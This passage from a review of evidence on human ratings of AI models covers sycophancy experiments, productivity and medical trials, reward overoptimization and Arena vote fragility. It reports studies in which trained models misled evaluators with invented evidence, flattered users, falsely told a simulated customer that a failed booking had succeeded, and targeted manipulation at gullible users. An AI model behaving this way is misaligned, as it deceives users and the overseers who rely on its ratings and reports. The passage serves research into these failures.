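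Error marking also relies on raters to find the errors, which for factual errors usually means checking sources. Hosking and colleagues asked the markers to use Wikipedia or Google, but the workers marked only 4.3% of ordinary answers as factually wrong, while the researchers found errors in 20.3%. Lack of time is the likely reason. Workers got £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically earned over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes reading both answers and checking each for seven kinds of error.

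Telling raters to check facts is therefore different from giving them the means to do it. Sharma and colleagues' workers weren't allowed to look anything up. Many of the misconceptions are easy to look up, so the workers might have done much better with a search engine and ten minutes for each one. An experiment on longer deadlines could also vary access to sources, to find out whether time or access matters more.

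Careful checking costs more, but an auditor may not need many answers. At £13 an hour, 15 minutes on a pair would cost £3.25, so a budget would cover about a fifth as many pairs as it would with three-minute ratings. If one answer in five contains a factual error, 200 well-checked answers are enough to estimate the rate to within about six percentage points. Thousands of three-minute ratings would give a more precise figure, but if the raters worked like those in Hosking and colleagues' study, that figure would be around 4% rather than 20%.

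## Experiments that compare ratings with what users gained

Even a rater who checks every fact in an answer judges only the answer, not how it affects the user. The user may misunderstand it, ignore it, or be persuaded by it to do something she regrets. Some researchers have therefore measured both what people think of an assistant and what happens when they use it.

Three recent studies make this comparison for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Participants rated assistants that were advising them, or that they imagined were advising them, unlike the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study. The results seem at first to contradict one another.

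### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, with analysis plans registered in advance. *Science* published an expanded version under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), with a third experiment that brings the total to 2,405 people.

In the first experiment, each participant read about one of four quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being the poster and read an AI system's reply, which either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the live experiment, participants described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a version from before the 2025 update that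 users criticized as too flattering. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat some participants' conduct as justified and the others' as unjustified.

In both experiments, people rated replies that took their side about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the assistant that gave those replies more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They were more convinced that they had been right, by about two points on a seven-point scale for the imagined quarrels and one point for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends, by 28% for the imagined quarrels and 10% for the real ones.

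A 9% difference in rated quality would matter on a leaderboard. In the live experiment the gap was 0.46 points, and its confidence interval implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, then about 59% of the time a random user of the affirming chatbot would give it a higher score than a random user of the condemning chatbot would give theirs. That is a lead of about 60 Elo points. Participants still rated the condemning chatbot fairly well, at roughly 5 out of 7 on average.

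In their written comments, people described the affirming chatbot as fair or unbiased about as often as they did the condemning one, so asking users whether the assistant was objective would not have exposed the problem. In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI system. Neither this label nor rewriting the replies in the voice of a close friend significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, though training a model to be warm may alter more than its tone. Participants who thought the adviser was more objective were swayed more.

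The amount of harm is harder to measure because Cheng and colleagues compared the affirming chatbot with one instructed to condemn the user, and had no group who thought about the quarrel alone. The results may have differed because the affirming chatbot made people less willing to apologize or because the condemning one made them more willing.

Nobody knew who had been in the wrong in the real quarrels, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants probably owed no apology and had good reason to give a lower rating to a chatbot that said they did. The imagined quarrels mostly avoid this problem because the critical reply matched the forum's verdict, but participants had nothing at stake in them. In all three experiments, people reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologized.

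### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

A condemning chatbot is an extreme comparison. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instead compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic, and the strongly sycophantic one was instructed never to say that the user was wrong.

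The researchers first tested the four versions on benchmarks. All four scored between 53% and 54.5% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, so the instructions had hardly changed what the model knew. The instructions had a much larger effect on how easily the model gave in to a user. In a version of TruthfulQA in which a simulated user keeps arguing for a wrong answer, final accuracy ranged from 81.9% for the objective version to 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

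Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three political questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, asked one of the versions for feedback and revised their drafts. A newer OpenAI model graded the emails from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback.

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective version (five-point scale) | Mean improvement in email score |
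|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People were clearly less satisfied with the objective version than with any of the others, and felt it treated their views with less respect. They also trusted it less than the default. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default for satisfaction, respect or trust. The default was already quite agreeable. It matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time on a set of questions about language research, where a neutral assistant would match it about half the time.

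The table's three columns come from three different tasks, so they don't show that people prefer inaccurate answers. The participants who gave satisfaction scores were discussing questions with no agreed answer. They never saw the model abandon a correct answer on TruthfulQA, so their scores couldn't reflect that. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this, and also that their instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its judgment. The objective version was told to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and be brief, and people may have disliked the bluntness more than the disagreement.

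The discussions' effect on people's opinions is also unclear. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. The objective version left people less confident in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the default. This is arguably a benefit if their arguments were weak, but nobody assessed whether they were.

Success is easier to measure for the emails, and the versions did about equally well on them. Adjusted for the quality of the first draft, the final scores of the other three versions were all within 0.05 points of the default's. But the confidence intervals extend to about 0.2 points and the average improvement was only 0.3, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in usefulness. The emails were simple complaints about wrong headphones and noisy neighbours, and 64% of the writers called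 their English advanced, so many of them probably needed little help. The satisfaction scores came from a different group of people, so nobody can check whether the writers who improved most were the most satisfied.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Unlike the study by Cheng and colleagues, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group of people who decided without a chatbot. Each of the 1,510 participants, all in the United States, faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money, and how much tax a hypothetical person owes. Most of the decisions carried real payments.

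Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary bot, or a chat with a more flattering one. The ordinary bot's prompt imitated the style of products such as ChatGPT. The flattering bot's prompt added one instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

The ordinary bot was already sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the flattering bot. To find out whether this entrenched people, the researchers compared participants who leaned towards a higher choice (sending more money, for example) with those who leaned towards a lower one. They fitted the equation

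$$\text{Choice} = \alpha + \beta_0\,\text{Up} + \beta_1\,(\text{Chat}\times\text{Up}) + \beta_2\,(\text{Chat}\times\text{Down}) + \epsilon$$

where Up, Down and Chat equal 1 if they apply to the participant and 0 if they don't. The effect of chatting on the gap between the two groups is $\beta_1 - \beta_2$. If the chat drives people further in the direction they were leaning, this number is positive.

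Talking to the ordinary bot narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had leaned up and people who had leaned down. Those who had leaned up chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no chat, and those who had leaned down chose 0.103 higher. Together, these shifts reduced the gap by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

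A smaller gap isn't necessarily a benefit, since people may have been right to lean as they did. But the researchers class seven of the tasks as objective, meaning they have a correct answer, and on these the ordinary bot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. This is evidence that chatting did more than make choices more random.

A more likely explanation is that the bot gave people useful information along with the flattery. One participant was leaning towards committing to many paid counting jobs. The bot agreed that more jobs could mean more money, then warned that repetitive work often takes longer than people expect.

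The flattering bot left the gap almost unchanged compared with no chat, so the extra flattery cancelled most of the ordinary bot's moderating effect. Participants also rated it slightly worse than the ordinary bot, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant.

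These ratings favoured the better adviser by only 0.07 points. Conlon and Schwardmann had about 10,000 ratings, but an auditor with a few hundred would almost certainly have missed a difference that small. People noticed the difference between models more easily, and gave the newer GPT-5.2 a usefulness rating 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o's.

People's confidence in their decisions was a worse guide than their ratings to how much a bot had helped them. The flattering bot made people more certain than the ordinary one did but reduced their errors by less, although the difference in errors wasn't always significant.

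### Why the three studies seem to disagree

| Study | Assistants compared | Ratings | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming and condemning | Affirming rated higher | Users of the affirming one felt more in the right and less willing to make amends |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, default and two sycophantic versions | Objective rated lowest, no clear difference among the rest | No detectable difference in how often opinions changed or in email quality |
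| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat, ordinary and flattering | Ordinary rated slightly above flattering | Ordinary bot moderated choices and reduced errors |

The ratings conflict much less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues checked that their affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial products do, so they were comparing something like a normal assistant with a very harsh one. Naveed and Fain compared a normal assistant with a blunt one. People preferred the normal assistant in both studies. The two studies that made an assistant more flattering than normal found that this did not raise its ratings. Naveed and Fain had too few participants to detect a fall of 0.07 points, so their null result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's small negative one.

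Ratings may therefore improve as an assistant becomes less critical, up to about the level of agreement that assistants already show, and then level off or fall slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have tuned their models to the amount of validation users like. All 54 other models they tested raised more points in favour of the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has not clearly grown since 2024. If this is right, user ratings give developers little reason to make assistants more sycophantic than they are, but a developer who made one noticeably more critical would get lower ratings.

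The effects on users differ partly because the studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares an ordinary chat with no chat. When Conlon and Schwardmann compare more flattery with less, the effect is in the same direction as in Cheng and colleagues' study. The same chatbot could make a person less stubborn than she would be on her own, but more stubborn than a critic would.

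The tasks also differ. Few people's self-respect depends on a tax estimate, but admitting fault in a quarrel is unpleasant, and people welcome an adviser who spares them that. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is involved. Researchers could test this by repeating the live quarrel experiment with two more groups, one that has no chat and one that talks to an even-handed chatbot.

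In the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, the bot that measurably helped people more also got the higher immediate rating. People there had a definite problem to solve, usually had money at stake, and could notice within a three-minute chat whether the bot told them anything new. In the imagined quarrels, people gave the less helpful assistant the higher rating, if one accepts the forum's verdict that the poster should have apologized. No one established which assistant did people more good in the real quarrels or the political discussions.

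### Working time and medical decisions

People also misjudge help when nobody is flattering them. In 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large public software projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they needed to do on those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one.

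Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and when they had finished, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

These programmers were experts judging their own work, yet they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. This was probably because each of them did each task only once. A programmer who spends two hours on a repair with AI can't see how long it would have taken without it. Waiting for a model to write code may also feel easier than writing it, and people may mistake less effort for less time.

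The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and in February 2026 it reported that programmers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, the true speed-up is larger. The earlier 2025 trial remains good evidence that a user's sense of having saved time can be badly wrong, though its 16 participants are too few to show how common this is.

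A user seeking medical advice can also come away without the right answer even when the assistant is able to give it. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to say what condition the patient might have and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

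When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. Participants often left out important symptoms, and some didn't follow the model's correct suggestions.

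Bean and colleagues measured decisions rather than approval, so their trial doesn't show what ratings these conversations would have received. It does show that a crowd worker judging the model's messages could correctly mark a reply as accurate, clear and helpful, yet miss that the user decided to stay at home with a condition that needed an ambulance. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but an auditor would have to test that with members of the public.

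### Rating after the consequences

If immediate ratings miss consequences, one remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues proposed this in *RLHS*, a 2025 paper, and called it hindsight feedback. Their main example is a shopping assistant that implies a product has a feature the customer wants. The customer is pleased with the advice and buys the product, and she would give a high rating if asked then. She would give a low one after finding that the feature is missing.

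Most of the evidence for hindsight feedback comes from simulations in which language models played customers. Assistants trained on immediate feedback got high satisfaction scores while the simulated customers ended up worse off. When the simulated customers learned about the product before giving feedback, assistants trained on that feedback served them better.

The researchers then had real people use the trained assistants in an online experiment. Those who used an assistant trained on hindsight feedback achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied than those who used one trained on immediate feedback. But all the hindsight feedback used in training came from simulated customers, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate real customers' later ratings would be, or how many customers would give them. Simulated people can also be poor substitutes for real ones. Bean and colleagues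 found that tests with simulated patients didn't predict the failures they saw with human participants.

Hindsight should improve ratings when a product lacks a feature, because the buyer soon finds out and knows whom to blame. It would have done little for METR's programmers, who overestimated the help they got even after finishing their work, because they didn't know how the work would have gone without that help. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologize to a friend has the same problem, since she won't find out how the friend would have responded to an apology.

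Luck also affects later ratings, because even a sensible investment can lose money. Averaging over many users removes much of the luck, but it doesn't show how those users would have done with a different assistant or with none. To find that out, an auditor has to assign people at random to different assistants, or to none, and measure the results herself. In the same trial, she could collect ratings both immediately and some weeks later to learn which are closer to the measured benefit for that kind of task.

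Rare harms would still be hard to find. A month later, many people who tried the bleach-and-vinegar recipe with a window open might report that their tiles were clean and that they would use the assistant again, while someone who ended up in hospital might never answer the survey.

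## What happens to ratings when a model is trained on them

Ratings can predict the quality of a model's ordinary answers quite well, but they stop doing so once a developer trains the model on them. Training makes highly rated answers more common, including those that raters like only because they missed the flaws. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

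### A worked example

Suppose the score that raters give an answer equals its quality plus the raters' error. Of every 1,000 answers a model writes, 899 are ordinary, with a quality of 5, and 100 are good, with a quality of 8. Raters score all of these correctly. The remaining answer is bad, with a quality of 2, but so persuasive that raters give it a 9.

The developer has the model write several answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The table shows the average score and quality of the answers kept.

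| Answers written per request | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| 5,000 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but persuasive enough to get the highest score. When a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten answers, almost all of the gain in score reflects better answers. With 1,000 to choose from, there is a 63% chance that at least one is bad but persuasive, and the developer then keeps it. The raters are as accurate as they were at the start. An auditor who had checked their scores on 200 answers picked at random would have had an 82% chance of finding no errors.

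Ordinary random error does less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case where quality $Q$ and error $Z$ are independent and both follow a bell curve. If the errors average zero and the average quality is $\mu$, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mu + (s - \mu)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

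When errors vary as much as quality does, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality. Quality therefore still rises whenever the score does. It falls only if something else goes wrong, such as the rare large errors in the table.

### Copied summaries and overoptimization

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case, in which OpenAI trained its GPT-2 model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles using 60,000 human judgments. For each judgment, a labeler picked the best of four summaries. The researchers call the resulting model a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, although it was good at skipping greetings and other preamble.

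Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

Copying kept the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the smart copier got 26 and 29 right, while a model trained to imitate human-written summaries got 8 and 19 right. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. But this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to what people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers mainly checked for copying because it is a quick way to ensure accuracy. The researchers warn that evaluating a model with the same labelers who trained it is "perilous", since a good result shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those labelers.

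In its next summarization project, OpenAI supervised its labelers more closely. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

The researchers also trained a series of models against an early version of their preference model, optimizing each more heavily than the last, and had labelers compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked them less than the preference model predicted, and eventually it tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. This is overoptimization, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime in which raising the proxy's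 score lowers the true reward.

The preference model failed here, but the labelers could see that the summaries had got worse, so a new round of human ratings was a good check.

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in much more detail, but without human judges. A preference model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which smaller preference models learned to predict its choices. The researchers then optimized language models against the smaller models and tracked what the large one thought of the results. Its score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

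$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constant $\alpha$ reflects the initial gain and $\beta$ the damage from overoptimization. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the score peaks when $d$ is about 7.4 and is back where it started at about 20. Larger preference models and more comparisons gave better results.

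Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues' experiment treated the large preference model's judgments as correct by definition. Human raters, however, can be wrong about what they want or whether an answer provides it, and the researchers name this difference as the main limitation of their work.

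### Raters who approve more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on a flawed signal also makes people's own judgments worse. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

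The evaluators for the reading task were 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Correct judgments earned more money in both tasks.

For the reading task, the researchers trained a model against two preference models in turn. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They had too few human judgments of programs to train a preference model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who tended to write a few simple tests.

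| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific preference model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preference model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

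Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved more of their answers. The third column gives the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific preference model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The evaluators were still trying after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model's training, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

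The trained reading model defended wrong answers more coherently and offered more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but more often passed the simple tests that people tried. The researchers hadn't told either model to mislead anyone.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. These models were right more often, and their false-positive rate rose much less, so the larger rise probably came from the flawed signal rather than from training in general. But approval rose only slightly or fell, so an auditor relying on it would have missed most of the improvement. On the reading task, many evaluators said they were unsure, because this training had not improved the model's explanations.

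Wen and colleagues trained small models from 2023, and both tasks were hard to judge in the time allowed. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of that length, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. The study didn't test how much better evaluators would do with more time or expertise. But the time pressure isn't unusual. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers apparently spent less than three minutes checking two answers.

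### Training on simulated users' approval

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes are free, so they appeal to developers as training data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on such votes, with language models playing all the users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated customer couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour when the user wanted approval for it.

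The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward such encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It could recognise them because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Most real conversations would probably offer a less clear cue.

Ratings would be a poor way to discover this. A random sample of 100 conversations would include about two of these users on average, and 13% of such samples would include none. Any who were included would give the model a thumbs-up. The manipulative models also often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

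Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could falsely reassure an auditor. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues accept that some of their simulated feedback is unrealistic, and argue only that a minority of real users plausibly give feedback like this. Their experiments show what training can do if such users exist, but don't measure how common they are. Evidence about real users has to come from deployed systems such as GPT-4o, whose 2025 update many people found too flattering.

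### Warmth and biased preference models

Training can also change more about a model than the quality that raters had in mind. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten in a warmer style, in a study published in *Nature* and first released as the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The rewriting instructions were to add empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend while keeping every fact the same. Even so, the resulting models were less reliable and more sycophantic.

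Raters played no part in that training, so the study isn't direct evidence about RLHF. It does suggest that ratings can mislead even when raters approve no false statements. If raters prefer warm answers, training on their choices could make a model warmer and, as a side effect, less accurate on other questions.

Preference models also still have some long-known biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference models, including several of the best available. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five also tended to prefer a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. A language model trained to score well on any of them would probably learn to sound more certain than it should.

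Attempts to remove length bias have sometimes gone too far. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school maths problems with short and long versions of correct ones. An older preference model favoured the long versions, while several newer ones penalized them so much that they chose the wrong answer more often. The researchers reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a specific part of each model's internal representation of an answer, but they class sycophancy as resistant to this kind of fix.

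### Possible remedies

Developers can collect fresh ratings as the model changes and retrain the preference model on them. This addresses the failure that Stiennon and colleagues saw, where the preference model missed bad summaries that people could recognise. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of training into $k$ rounds, with a new preference model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final score. They didn't test this, and their calculation assumes every round works as well as the first.

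Collecting new ratings during training doesn't correct a mistake that raters keep making. When Ziegler and colleagues did so, labelers preferred the resulting summaries roughly two to one over those from a model trained only on ratings of the original model's output, but the model trained on new ratings still learned to summarize by copying selected passages from the source text.

Held-out raters, who took no part in producing the training data, protect against the quirks of particular people. OpenAI's held-out contractors liked InstructGPT about as much as the contractors who produced its training data, which is good evidence that its success didn't depend on such quirks. But different people can miss the same errors when they are similarly rushed. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task were also held out, since other people's judgments had trained the preference models, and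 the trained model still misled them.

Another approach is to limit optimization. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score as the model moves away from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping the training early, though they caution that the result may depend on their settings. Stopping early works only if someone knows when to stop. In the worked example, the developer should stop at about 38 answers per request, but she could learn that only by measuring quality, because the score keeps rising up to 5,000.

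Raters may also do better with help finding errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to critique code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. Human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, yet they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did. For errors ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

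CriticGPT also invents bugs, which could lead a rater to reject a sound answer. Contractors who edited its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. This is promising for audits, but OpenAI built CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same underlying model, so an auditor would do better with a critic from another developer and should test it on planted errors first.

### Choosing raters and instructions for an audit

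An audit shouldn't reuse the raters and instructions that trained the model. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, the labelers who had taught the model to copy then graded its copies above human writing. New labelers who had been told how to judge copying might have given very different scores.

The evidence that new raters alone make much difference is weak. OpenAI's two groups of contractors gave similar results, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators were new but easily misled. The case for giving raters more time, reliable sources or an independent critique, so that they can check more, is stronger. It is still partly indirect, because none of these studies had the original raters and better-equipped ones judge the same overoptimized model.

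An auditor can measure the problem on tasks with known solutions by having raters judge the model's answers from before and after it was trained on ratings. If they approve a larger share of the wrong answers after training, a rise in approval isn't evidence that the model has improved. She can't run this test on stories, which have no right answer, but much of what she wants to know about a story is whether people enjoy it.

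## Votes and user feedback in deployed systems

Most people who rate deployed systems are volunteers or customers. They write their own requests and judge the answers for their own purposes, usually without pay, training or instructions. They know what they meant to ask, but nobody can require them to check a fact or spend ten minutes on an answer before rating it.

Much of the evidence about user votes and feedback applies to paid crowd workers too. How many votes it takes to change a ranking, or how much a developer gains by publishing only its best score, depends on arithmetic rather than on who votes. Users' preference for long answers probably carries over, since paid raters share it. Their dislike of refusals may not, because users wanted the answer, while crowd workers may have instructions to reward a proper refusal.

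### How Arena collects votes

The best-known source of volunteer votes is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two anonymous models side by side, and can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it.

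By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people voted on the first reply. The requests were varied, and the largest of 600 topics made up about 1% of them. The researchers expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. They also wrote that their study assessed helpfulness but overlooked safety.

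The audience has grown a great deal since then. In a funding announcement, LMArena (2026) claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. These users may still not be typical, because people who visit a site to compare chatbots may want different things from people who use one at work.

### Agreement with experts

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge 160 randomly chosen comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. These experts looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. Arena's voters agreed with them between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time, depending on the expert and the weaker model. The experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time for one weaker model and 89.8% for the other. The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and blamed most of the shortfall on voters who made mistakes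 or overlooked factual errors.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because voters and experts both usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. Against Llama 2, for instance, it won 81.2% of the time with Arena's voters and 89.4% with one of the experts. At those rates, the voters and the expert would agree on about 75% of comparisons even if their choices on particular items were unrelated, and they actually agreed on 72.8%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranges from roughly −0.1 to 0.4 across the four pairings of voters with an expert. These estimates are rough because they ignore ties, but the experts' agreement with each other in one of the two sets is also low, at about 0.2.

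Like the crowd workers' labels in MultiPref, the votes ranked the models in the same order as the experts did, but they are weaker evidence about any particular comparison.

Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, later reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It attributes this to voters rewarding answers that look impressive. That may be partly right, but MultiPref's paired experts disagreed with each other at a similar rate. Without a second reviewer, nobody can tell how many of the 500 votes were mistakes.

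### Rankings that depend on two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the model in first place. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry scores to confirm the change.

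Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and the two votes were losses by one of them to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena, which ranked 43rd and 45th. An upset affects the fitted scores more than an expected result does because the formula gives it such a low probability. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention. They may also have judged correctly, since a weak model sometimes gives the better answer.

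| Dataset | Judge | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

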